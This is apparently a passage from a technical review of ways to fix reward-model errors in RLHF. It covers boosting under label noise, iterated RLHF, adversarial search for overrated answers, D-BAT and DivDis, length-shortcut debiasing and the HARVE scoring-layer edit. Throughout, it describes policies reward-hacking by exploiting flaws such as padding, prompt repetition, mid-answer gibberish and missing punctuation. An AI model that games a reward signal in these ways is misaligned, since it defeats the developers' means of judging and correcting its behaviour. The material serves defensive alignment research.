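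Liu and colleagues had to know the groups to choose the stopping point. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, below that of ordinary training. On Waterbirds, 119 validation images with group labels were enough, but somebody had to know that the background was the problem. A developer can sort preference pairs by length, but not by a bias that nobody has noticed.

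JTT also differs from boosting in that it discards the first model. A boosted sum keeps the first model, so the second component has to outweigh that model's bias. Repeated corrections may also cause problems. In a variant that updated the list of mistakes during the second model's training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 passes but 77.1% with one every 10. Boosting freezes each component before it computes new residuals, so this comparison is only weak evidence of what a long sequence would do.

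### Wrong labels as errors to correct

A boosting algorithm cannot distinguish a mislabelled pair from a mistake by the earlier components. The Bradley-Terry loss limits the influence of any one pair, which should reduce the damage from mislabelling. But Long and Servedio (2009) prove in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that such a limit does not always prevent failure.

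Their theorem covers every loss φ(m) that is convex and smooth, never rises as the margin m grows, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero for large margins. These include the losses of AdaBoost and Bradley-Terry. For any such loss and any rate of random label reversals above zero and below one half, there is a set of four examples on which boosting with the noisy labels gets half wrong, even though some weighted sum of two fixed components classifies all four correctly. Stopping after any number of rounds doesn't prevent this. Limiting the total size of the components' weights still leaves the error close to one half on a similar set.

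The construction also applies directly to preference pairs. Each number below is the difference between a component's scores for the better and the worse answer. The last column comes from minimising the Bradley-Terry loss with 10% of the labels reversed, which gives the components weights of 2.45 and 9.27.

| Pair | Gap from component 1 | Gap from component 2 | Margin of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
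| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Component 1 ranks all four pairs correctly, and with clean labels its weight could be very large. With noisy labels, a large weight greatly increases the loss on the reversed copies of pair 1, so the weight stays near 2.5. At that weight, the two scores within each of the other three pairs are almost equal. Component 2 can then lower the loss by widening the correct margin on pair 4, although the weighted sum then misranks pairs 2 and 3 by small margins. The average loss is 0.561 for the weighted sum and 0.587 for component 1 alone at its best weight.

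The result depends on the components being fixed. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that the failure comes from allowing only weighted sums of given components, not from the convex loss or boosting. Their boosting algorithm can also add a component on only part of the input space, as a decision tree does. With the same convex losses and noisy examples, it learned the correct predictions at any noise level when it built trees, but failed when it built only weighted sums.

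A neural network is similarly flexible. If it could set the four margins above freely, the lowest loss would give each pair a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and rank all of them correctly, which avoids the theorem's failure. But this assumes that the training data contain both the correct and the reversed version of every pair. Most real preference pairs appear once, with one label, and a large network's flexibility makes it easier to memorise a wrong label instead of averaging it with correct ones. In the swapped-label experiment by Ramé and colleagues, reward models memorised many such errors.

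### Robust losses and soft labels

Another way to limit the harm is to change the loss. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in support of BrownBoost, an algorithm by Yoav Freund. The theorem doesn't apply to BrownBoost because its loss is not convex. The paper describes LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, as less sensitive to noise than AdaBoost but still vulnerable when the noise is high.

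A convex loss can also be robust if it is allowed to fall below zero. The simplest example is the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m. Random label reversals scale its slope but don't change the best direction for the parameters. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) shows that on some clean data sets that a linear model could classify perfectly, minimising this loss gives a classifier that is right only half the time. It also shows that a boosting algorithm can choose the same component repeatedly, because the slope is −1 at every margin and so every example keeps the same weight in every round.

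Boosting makes its components differ by concentrating on examples that earlier components got wrong. This concentration also makes wrong labels more harmful, so a loss that reduces the harm tends to reduce the variety too. The Bradley-Terry loss caps each example's influence, which places it between losses that concentrate heavily on these examples and losses that do so very little.

Soft labels avoid part of this conflict by replacing "A won" with an estimate p of the probability that people prefer A. The residual becomes p − σ(m), which is zero at a finite margin m. For p = 0.75, it is zero when A leads by 1.1 points. Beyond that it is negative, so training on the pair reduces the lead. The next component is then no longer trained to correct a minority vote as if it were an error.

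*Command A* sets the soft label p for part of its data using either how strongly people preferred an answer or the predictions of several models. It uses 0.999 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. The reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but that score reflects the whole recipe, not just soft labels. Soft labels require several votes, a rating of preference strength or a trustworthy model, and if most voters share a bias, p reflects that bias.

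A smaller step size is a weaker remedy. In the four-pair example, the loss is convex and has only one minimum, so boosting with smaller steps moves towards the same minimum more slowly. Stopping early may help on other data, particularly if the model fits common patterns before it fits individual wrong labels, but the theorem rules out a general guarantee.

### Which shared errors boosting can reach

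The shared errors discussed earlier come from the pretrained base, consistent biases in the labels, and missing labels for the answers a policy learns to write. Boosting can correct only the errors that appear in the residuals on the training pairs.

| Shared error | What the training pairs show | Can boosting correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The base favours a feature that people often reject | Labels contradict the error | Yes, if the first component has not memorised those pairs and a later one can represent the correction |
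| The base favours a feature that does not affect the labels in the data | No clear evidence either way | No |
| Labellers favour a feature that adds no quality | Labels endorse the error | No, and a closer fit reproduces it more exactly |
| The policy writes a kind of answer missing from the data | Nothing | No, except by luck in how the components generalise |

In the first row, the alternative to boosting is ordinary training on more pairs, which removed most of the difference between Christian and colleagues' Gemma and Llama reward models. Boosting might do the same with fewer pairs by concentrating on the ones that contradict the base, but nobody seems to have tested this.

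Where the labels don't determine the scores, components that start from the same base share the same tendencies. This is consistent with the theory of Zhai and colleagues, in which the final model depends on the starting parameters and the training examples, but not on how the examples are weighted. They suggest better starting points and more data as remedies. A boosted sequence could use a different pretrained base for each component, because it adds the components' scores and does not merge their parameters. Any gain might then come from the different bases, as it does in a pretraining-seed ensemble, so a fair comparison would give boosting and the ensemble the same set of bases.

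Biased labels defeat boosting even with unlimited clean votes. Suppose people choose as if quality were q + c, where c is a shared liking for padded answers. For a pair whose answers differ by Δq in quality and Δc in padding appeal, the average residual is

σ(Δq + Δc) − σ(m)

The residual is zero when m = Δq + Δc, so boosting stops once the model has learned the full bias. If the model gave padding less credit than the full bias does, the residual would be nonzero, and the next component would increase that credit, making the model more biased.

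Answers missing from the data do not affect the loss on the training pairs or on held-out pairs of the same kind. Coste and colleagues trained small reward models on clean labels and found that slight differences in validation loss did not predict which models a search over answers would exploit. The search exploited some of the models, but not the one with the highest validation loss. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests adding reward models until the validation loss stops improving. That rule can prevent overfitting to ordinary pairs, but it cannot detect errors on answers that only an optimised policy would write, so a developer would need new labels for those answers.

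## Training later reward models on answers the policy exploits

Boosting works with a fixed set of preference pairs, so it cannot correct an error that appears only on answers the policy learns to write. Other sequential methods gather evidence about those answers. The most direct one repeats the whole training process in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the preference pairs available so far.
2. Optimise a policy against it.
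3. Sample answers from the policy and look for ones that the reward model overrates.
4. Label these answers, or add pairs in which they lose.
5. Train the next reward model on the new data, usually together with the old.

In the example where the longer answer won all ten pairs, boosting kept choosing the length rule because no pair contradicted it. A policy trained on that rule writes padded answers. If a judge then prefers a concise answer to a padded one, that pair gives the training data a counterexample to the rule. If the current reward model scores the padded answer 3 points higher, the new pair has a pull of 0.95 under the Bradley-Terry loss, compared with 0.05 for a pair the model ranks correctly by the same margin.

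Boosting also freezes each component and adds a correction to it, while the experiments below replace the old reward model with a new one trained from the same starting point. The new model therefore doesn't have to offset the old one's mistakes.

### Four rounds of iterated RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this loop with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters served as a simulated judge, picking the better answer. The experiments ran for four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds, and varied what was carried over from one round to the next.

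| Carried between rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | The newest only, all of them, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Using all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The newest only, the mean or minimum of all their scores, or a weight average | Small differences at 70 million parameters |
| Policy | Restart from the original, continue from the last round, or start between the two | Restarting was the most robust |

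In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at high divergence whichever pairs the reward model trained on. Training on all the pairs gave the highest scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200.

By the fourth round, the pooled set held four times as many pairs as the first round's set, which could explain its advantage. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs in each round also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so at least part of the improvement came from labelling a later policy's answers.

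Gains shrank quickly and, for most methods, levelled off after three rounds. Some reward hacking remained after four. Wolf and colleagues drew both answers in each pair from the same policy, which may have made some errors hard to correct. For example, if a policy writes lists half the time, half of its pairs compare a list with an ordinary answer, but fewer than 10% do if it writes lists 95% of the time. The labels then provide little evidence about whether lists deserve their high scores.

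Combining reward models from different rounds helped little at the smaller size. The mean of their scores did not significantly beat the newest model alone, and a weight-averaged reward model differed noticeably from the ensemble only at medium KL divergences. At 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores performed substantially better and came close to pooling all the data.

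One drawback of averaging the reward models' scores is that early mistakes persist. Suppose the first reward model overrates padded answers by 4 points and the next three score them correctly. The mean of the four still overrates them by 1 point, while the newest model alone does not. A boosted sequence would instead train a later component to subtract the 4 points.

Policies can carry mistakes forward too. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy, its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to falling entropy: the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. When they instead started from a point between the old and new parameters, scores improved steadily on average, but the runs with the worst reward hacking did not recover.

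The gold model defined quality, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, so its labels could not be biased. But human judges who liked padding would prefer the padded answers in every round, and each new reward model would learn that preference.

### Searching for overrated answers

A policy in ordinary training produces many answers that the reward model scores correctly, and labelling those teaches it little. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy whose only job is to find overrated answers. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a target reward model R₁ and a comparison model R₂, with both sets of scores scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacking policy receives the reward

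R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)

provided that R₁ scores the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Answers below that threshold earn a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the policy gains most from answers that the target rates above average and the comparison model rates very low.

The method labels the results without human annotators. It keeps only answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers. Each of these becomes the rejected answer in a new pair, and the preferred answer is an ordinary one that the target model scores above average. The method adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trains a new reward model from scratch on the combined set. After two rounds, the search no longer produced successful attacks.

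The search found crude flaws in three large public reward models. The table shows how often human judges preferred the ordinary answer when the target reward model preferred the attack. Each rate is based on about 50 pairs.

| Target | Example of a flaw it rewarded | Success of Adv-RM | Success of ordinary over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
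| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | No punctuation | 79% | 18% |

The models mostly did not share these flaws. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to others, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not work on the other.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the effect on later training using reward models with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The highest gold-model score during training rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that scores declined later and by less. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%.

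Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model overfitted to them. Two rounds of the procedure plus normal training took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for normal training alone.

### Can disagreement reveal a shared error?

With each score again written as true quality plus a shared and a specific error, rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ, and leaving aside rescaling, the attacking policy's reward is

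R₁ − λR₂ = u₁ − λu₂ − (λ − 1)(q + c)

With λ = 1, quality and the shared error cancel, leaving only disagreement. A larger λ adds a reward for answers with a low q + c. This doesn't steer the search toward bad answers that both models overrate, because the shared error offsets their low quality and leaves q + c normal. The following example uses λ = 10 and a threshold of 0.

| Answer | True quality | R₁ | R₂ | Reward for the attacking policy |
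|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overrated by R₁ only | −3 | 1 | −3 | 31 |
| Ordinary, slightly overrated by R₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated equally by both | −3 | 1 | 1 | −9 |

The answer with the shared error ranks last, below one with little wrong with it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss answers that all the reward models overrate. More generally, scores alone cannot reveal a shared error.

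Which errors count as shared depends on the comparison model. In the simulated experiments, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data, so any bias from their pretrained base, like that measured by Eisenstein and colleagues, was part of the shared error c. When the target was the Skywork model, which is built on Gemma, the comparison model came from the Llama family. Comparing them could reveal errors inherited from Gemma, but not a bias present in both models' training labels.

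The automatic labels can also be wrong, because the procedure marks a good answer as rejected if the comparison model badly underrates it. Replacing the comparison model with an outside judge would help only if the judge did not share the target's errors. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool language-model judges. Llama 405B belongs to the same family as the target, which could have contributed to its low rate, although they did not test this.

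Iterated RLHF can find errors that this search misses, because its judge labels the policy's answers whether or not the reward models agree on them. As the policy learns to exploit a shared error, more of the sampled answers contain it. But a smaller share of the labels go to mistakes than in the search. In the simulated tests of Adv-RM, a policy trained well past its best point produced a successful attack on only about 8% of new prompts. Many of its answers had minor quirks, such as too much formatting, but were otherwise good.

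### Agreeing on the labels and differing elsewhere

Disagreement can also be part of the training objective. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained image classifiers one after another with a method called D-BAT. The first model h₁ trains normally. The second model h₂ must fit the same labelled examples but give different answers on a separate, unlabelled set, so it minimises

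loss of h₂ on the labelled examples + α · A(h₁, h₂) on the unlabelled examples

For two classes, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the models assign to the first class. The agreement penalty on one example is

A = −log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂)

The penalty is 1.71 if both models give a probability of 0.9, and 0.20 if the second gives 0.1 instead. For a reward model, each p would be the predicted probability that one answer beats another, and the unlabelled set could be pairs of the policy's answers.

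This approach could help where boosting fails, such as when length predicts every preference in the data. The agreement penalty pushes the second model towards any other feature that also fits the labels. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which two features predict the training labels equally well. If the first model uses one feature, and the unlabelled set contains every combination in which the two conflict, the best second model uses the other feature.

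"Agree to Disagree" tested D-BAT on images, and several of the training sets contained an irrelevant feature. The table gives test accuracy for an ordinary model and for the better of two D-BAT models that used unlabelled images from the test distribution.

| Task | Ordinary model | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matched the label in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Clothing beside a digit that matched it in training | 52.9% | 94.8% |
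| Vehicles beside a digit that matched them in training | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Tumours in images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Household objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The source of the unlabelled images mattered. When they showed neither cars nor trucks, accuracy on the vehicle task was only 58.0%.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a similar method, DivDis, which trains several output layers on one shared network at the same time rather than sequentially. It makes their predictions on unlabelled examples as close to statistically independent as possible by minimising the mutual information between them. It does not maximise disagreement, because two classifiers that always give opposite answers may rely on the same feature and differ only in which answer they assign to it.

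### Choosing between the resulting models

Both reward models fit the labelled data, so those data do not help choose between them. Averaging their scores only partly solves the problem. If one model rewards length and the other rewards support for an answer's claims, the average still gives length half its original reward.

Lee and colleagues ask for labels on the examples where the output layers disagree most, then keep whichever layer is most accurate on them. They used 16 labels by default, and on one task a single label was enough. In a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird during training, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, against 34.8% for an ordinary two-member ensemble. Applying the same selection step to the ordinary ensemble gave only 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds independently of the background.

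Human preferences are noisier than image labels, but choosing between two reward models would still take few votes. If one model is right on every pair where the two disagree, and each human vote matches the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of 15 votes on those pairs selects the right model about 98% of the time. But if voters consistently prefer padded answers, they will select the model that rewards padding, and more votes will make that choice more likely.

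*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an independent evaluation, found that the performance of both methods depends on how often the shortcut gives the right answer on the unlabelled data. D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was always wrong there, and DivDis when it was right half the time. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. For a reward model whose shortcut is to prefer longer answers, this proportion would be how often the longer of two policy answers is better, which a developer cannot know without labels.

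Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best combination of network and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and that training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement. Selecting among the models cannot recover the right feature if none of them has learned it. A shared pretrained base could therefore limit this approach, as it limits ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed.

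Pagliardini and colleagues describe another way for D-BAT to fail. If the second model can easily tell labelled from unlabelled examples, it can copy the first model on the labelled ones and reverse its answers on the rest, without learning anything new. Preference data often come from different language models than the policy, so differences in style could make the two kinds of example easy to tell apart. Both methods have been tested on image and text classification, but nobody appears to have applied them to reward models.

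### Holding a known shortcut fixed

A developer who already suspects length can model it directly. The two-stage version of this idea, which Clark and colleagues and He and colleagues published in 2019, first trains a model that captures only the shortcut. For reward models, let b be its score, and hold it fixed while the main reward model r trains on

−log σ((b(x, y⁺) − b(x, y⁻)) + (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))

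If the length model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, the main model's training starts with a gradient of size 0.12 for a pair that the longer answer won and 0.88 for a pair that the shorter answer won. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs that length cannot explain. This is one round of gradient boosting, except that the developer discards the length model afterward and uses only the main model.

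Discarding the length model can correct a bias in the labels, which boosting cannot do, because it adds the developer's judgement that length adds no quality. But the correction can go too far. Suppose people's choices favour longer answers by 0.5 points per extra 100 words, all of it bias, and longer answers in the data also tend to support their claims better. A model that sees only length might then assign 0.9 points per 100 words, because it attributes some of the benefit of better support to length. For the sum to match people's choices, the main model has to subtract 0.4 points per 100 words. Once the length model is discarded, the remaining reward penalises length, which should have no effect.

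*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to reward models but trained both parts together. The shortcut model was smaller than the main model (560 million parameters against 7 billion) and was trained with a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, so that it would pick up length more easily than meaning. Only the main model scored the policy's answers, and its scores were spread more evenly across answer lengths than an ordinary reward model's. But the design doesn't restrict the shortcut model to length, so it may also learn simple signs of real quality, which the final reward would then undervalue.

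*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) alternates between the two models, switching every eight training steps. One model learns to predict the reward model's scores from length. During the reward model's turns, that prediction stays fixed, and the loss is

Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

Here r̂ is the score predicted from length, and ρ is its correlation with the actual score r. Pushing ρ to zero also removes any part of the relationship between length and score that reflects useful detail.

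Some corrections for length bias don't need a second round of training. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on reward models for mathematical reasoning, lists several, including penalizing each answer in proportion to its length and subtracting from its score the average score of answers with similar lengths. Another method adjusts the weight on length for each query, since some questions need long answers.

### Editing the scoring layer

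Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove known flaws without any further training. Write the score as w · h, with w for the scoring layer's weights and h for the network's final internal state. HARVE starts from matched pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one that contains a particular flaw, and keeps the pairs on which the reward model prefers the hacked answer. The average difference in h between the hacked and good answers, scaled to length one, gives a direction v for that flaw. With a single direction, the edit is

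w_new = w − α(w · v)v

With several flaws, HARVE removes the part of w that lies in the space spanned by all their directions.

The edit multiplies the scoring layer's weight along v by (1 − α), so at α = 1 the direction no longer affects the score. Liu and colleagues chose values of α between 1.10 and 2.50 for the eight reward models they tested. Because all of these are above 1, the edit turned a reward for the flaw into a penalty in every model. On the pairs that defined the direction, this reverses the average score gap between the hacked and the good answer.

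Their benchmark covers 13 kinds of flaw in 1,203 matched pairs, including fake authority and missing caveats. Much of it concerns law, policy and compliance. For each reward model, they targeted the three or four professional-domain flaws it handled worst. The table averages their results across the eight models.

| | Targeted flaws: good answer preferred | Other flaws: good answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
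| Original reward model | 62% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned with the same examples | 70% | 82% |
| HARVE | 86% | 81% |

On flaws outside the target set, the edit lowered three of the eight models' scores by up to 1.9 points. Liu and colleagues also report gains on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, but they used it to help choose α, so it is not an independent check.

The eight models had different weaknesses. On one kind of fake authority, they preferred the good answer between 34% and 98% of the time. On one kind of broken reasoning, no model preferred it more than 79% of the time, so the models may partly share this error. HARVE can reduce such an error because people wrote the examples and decided which answer was better, so the edit does not depend on disagreement between reward models.

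Like linear scoring layers on a frozen network, HARVE cannot separate two answers that have the same internal state. It may also remove useful information that lies along the same direction as a flaw. The tests used fixed pairs, so they don't show what a policy would learn from an edited reward model. The policy could find a flaw that none of the examples contained.

### What the outside information costs

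The methods need different information before they start, and some replace human labels with compute or with an assumption about what quality is.

| Method | What the developer must have or know | Labels or other cost in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | A reliable judge of the latest policy's answers | 1,000 new comparisons per round, from a simulated judge |
| Adversarial training | A comparison model with different errors | No human labels for training, but three times the compute |
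| D-BAT and DivDis | Unlabelled examples on which the possible features conflict | Labels to choose a model, 16 by default in DivDis |
| Shortcut debiasing | The shortcut, and how much of its effect is bias | No new labels, but a second model to train |
| HARVE | Good and hacked examples of each flaw | About 20 training pairs per flaw, plus pairs for choosing α |

Labeling can cost more than the number of labels suggests. For the professional part of the HARVE benchmark, two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model wrote the hacked versions, and three law students reviewed every pair. In general chat, comparisons are easier to make but less certain. If one voter picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time but costs three times as much.

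Shared errors take a lot of checking to find because disagreement between the models doesn't show where they are. If a shared error affects 1% of a policy's answers, a developer has to check about 300 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking the highest-scoring answers first should take fewer labels, since optimisation favours overrated answers. The developer has to repeat the check on new answers as the policy changes.
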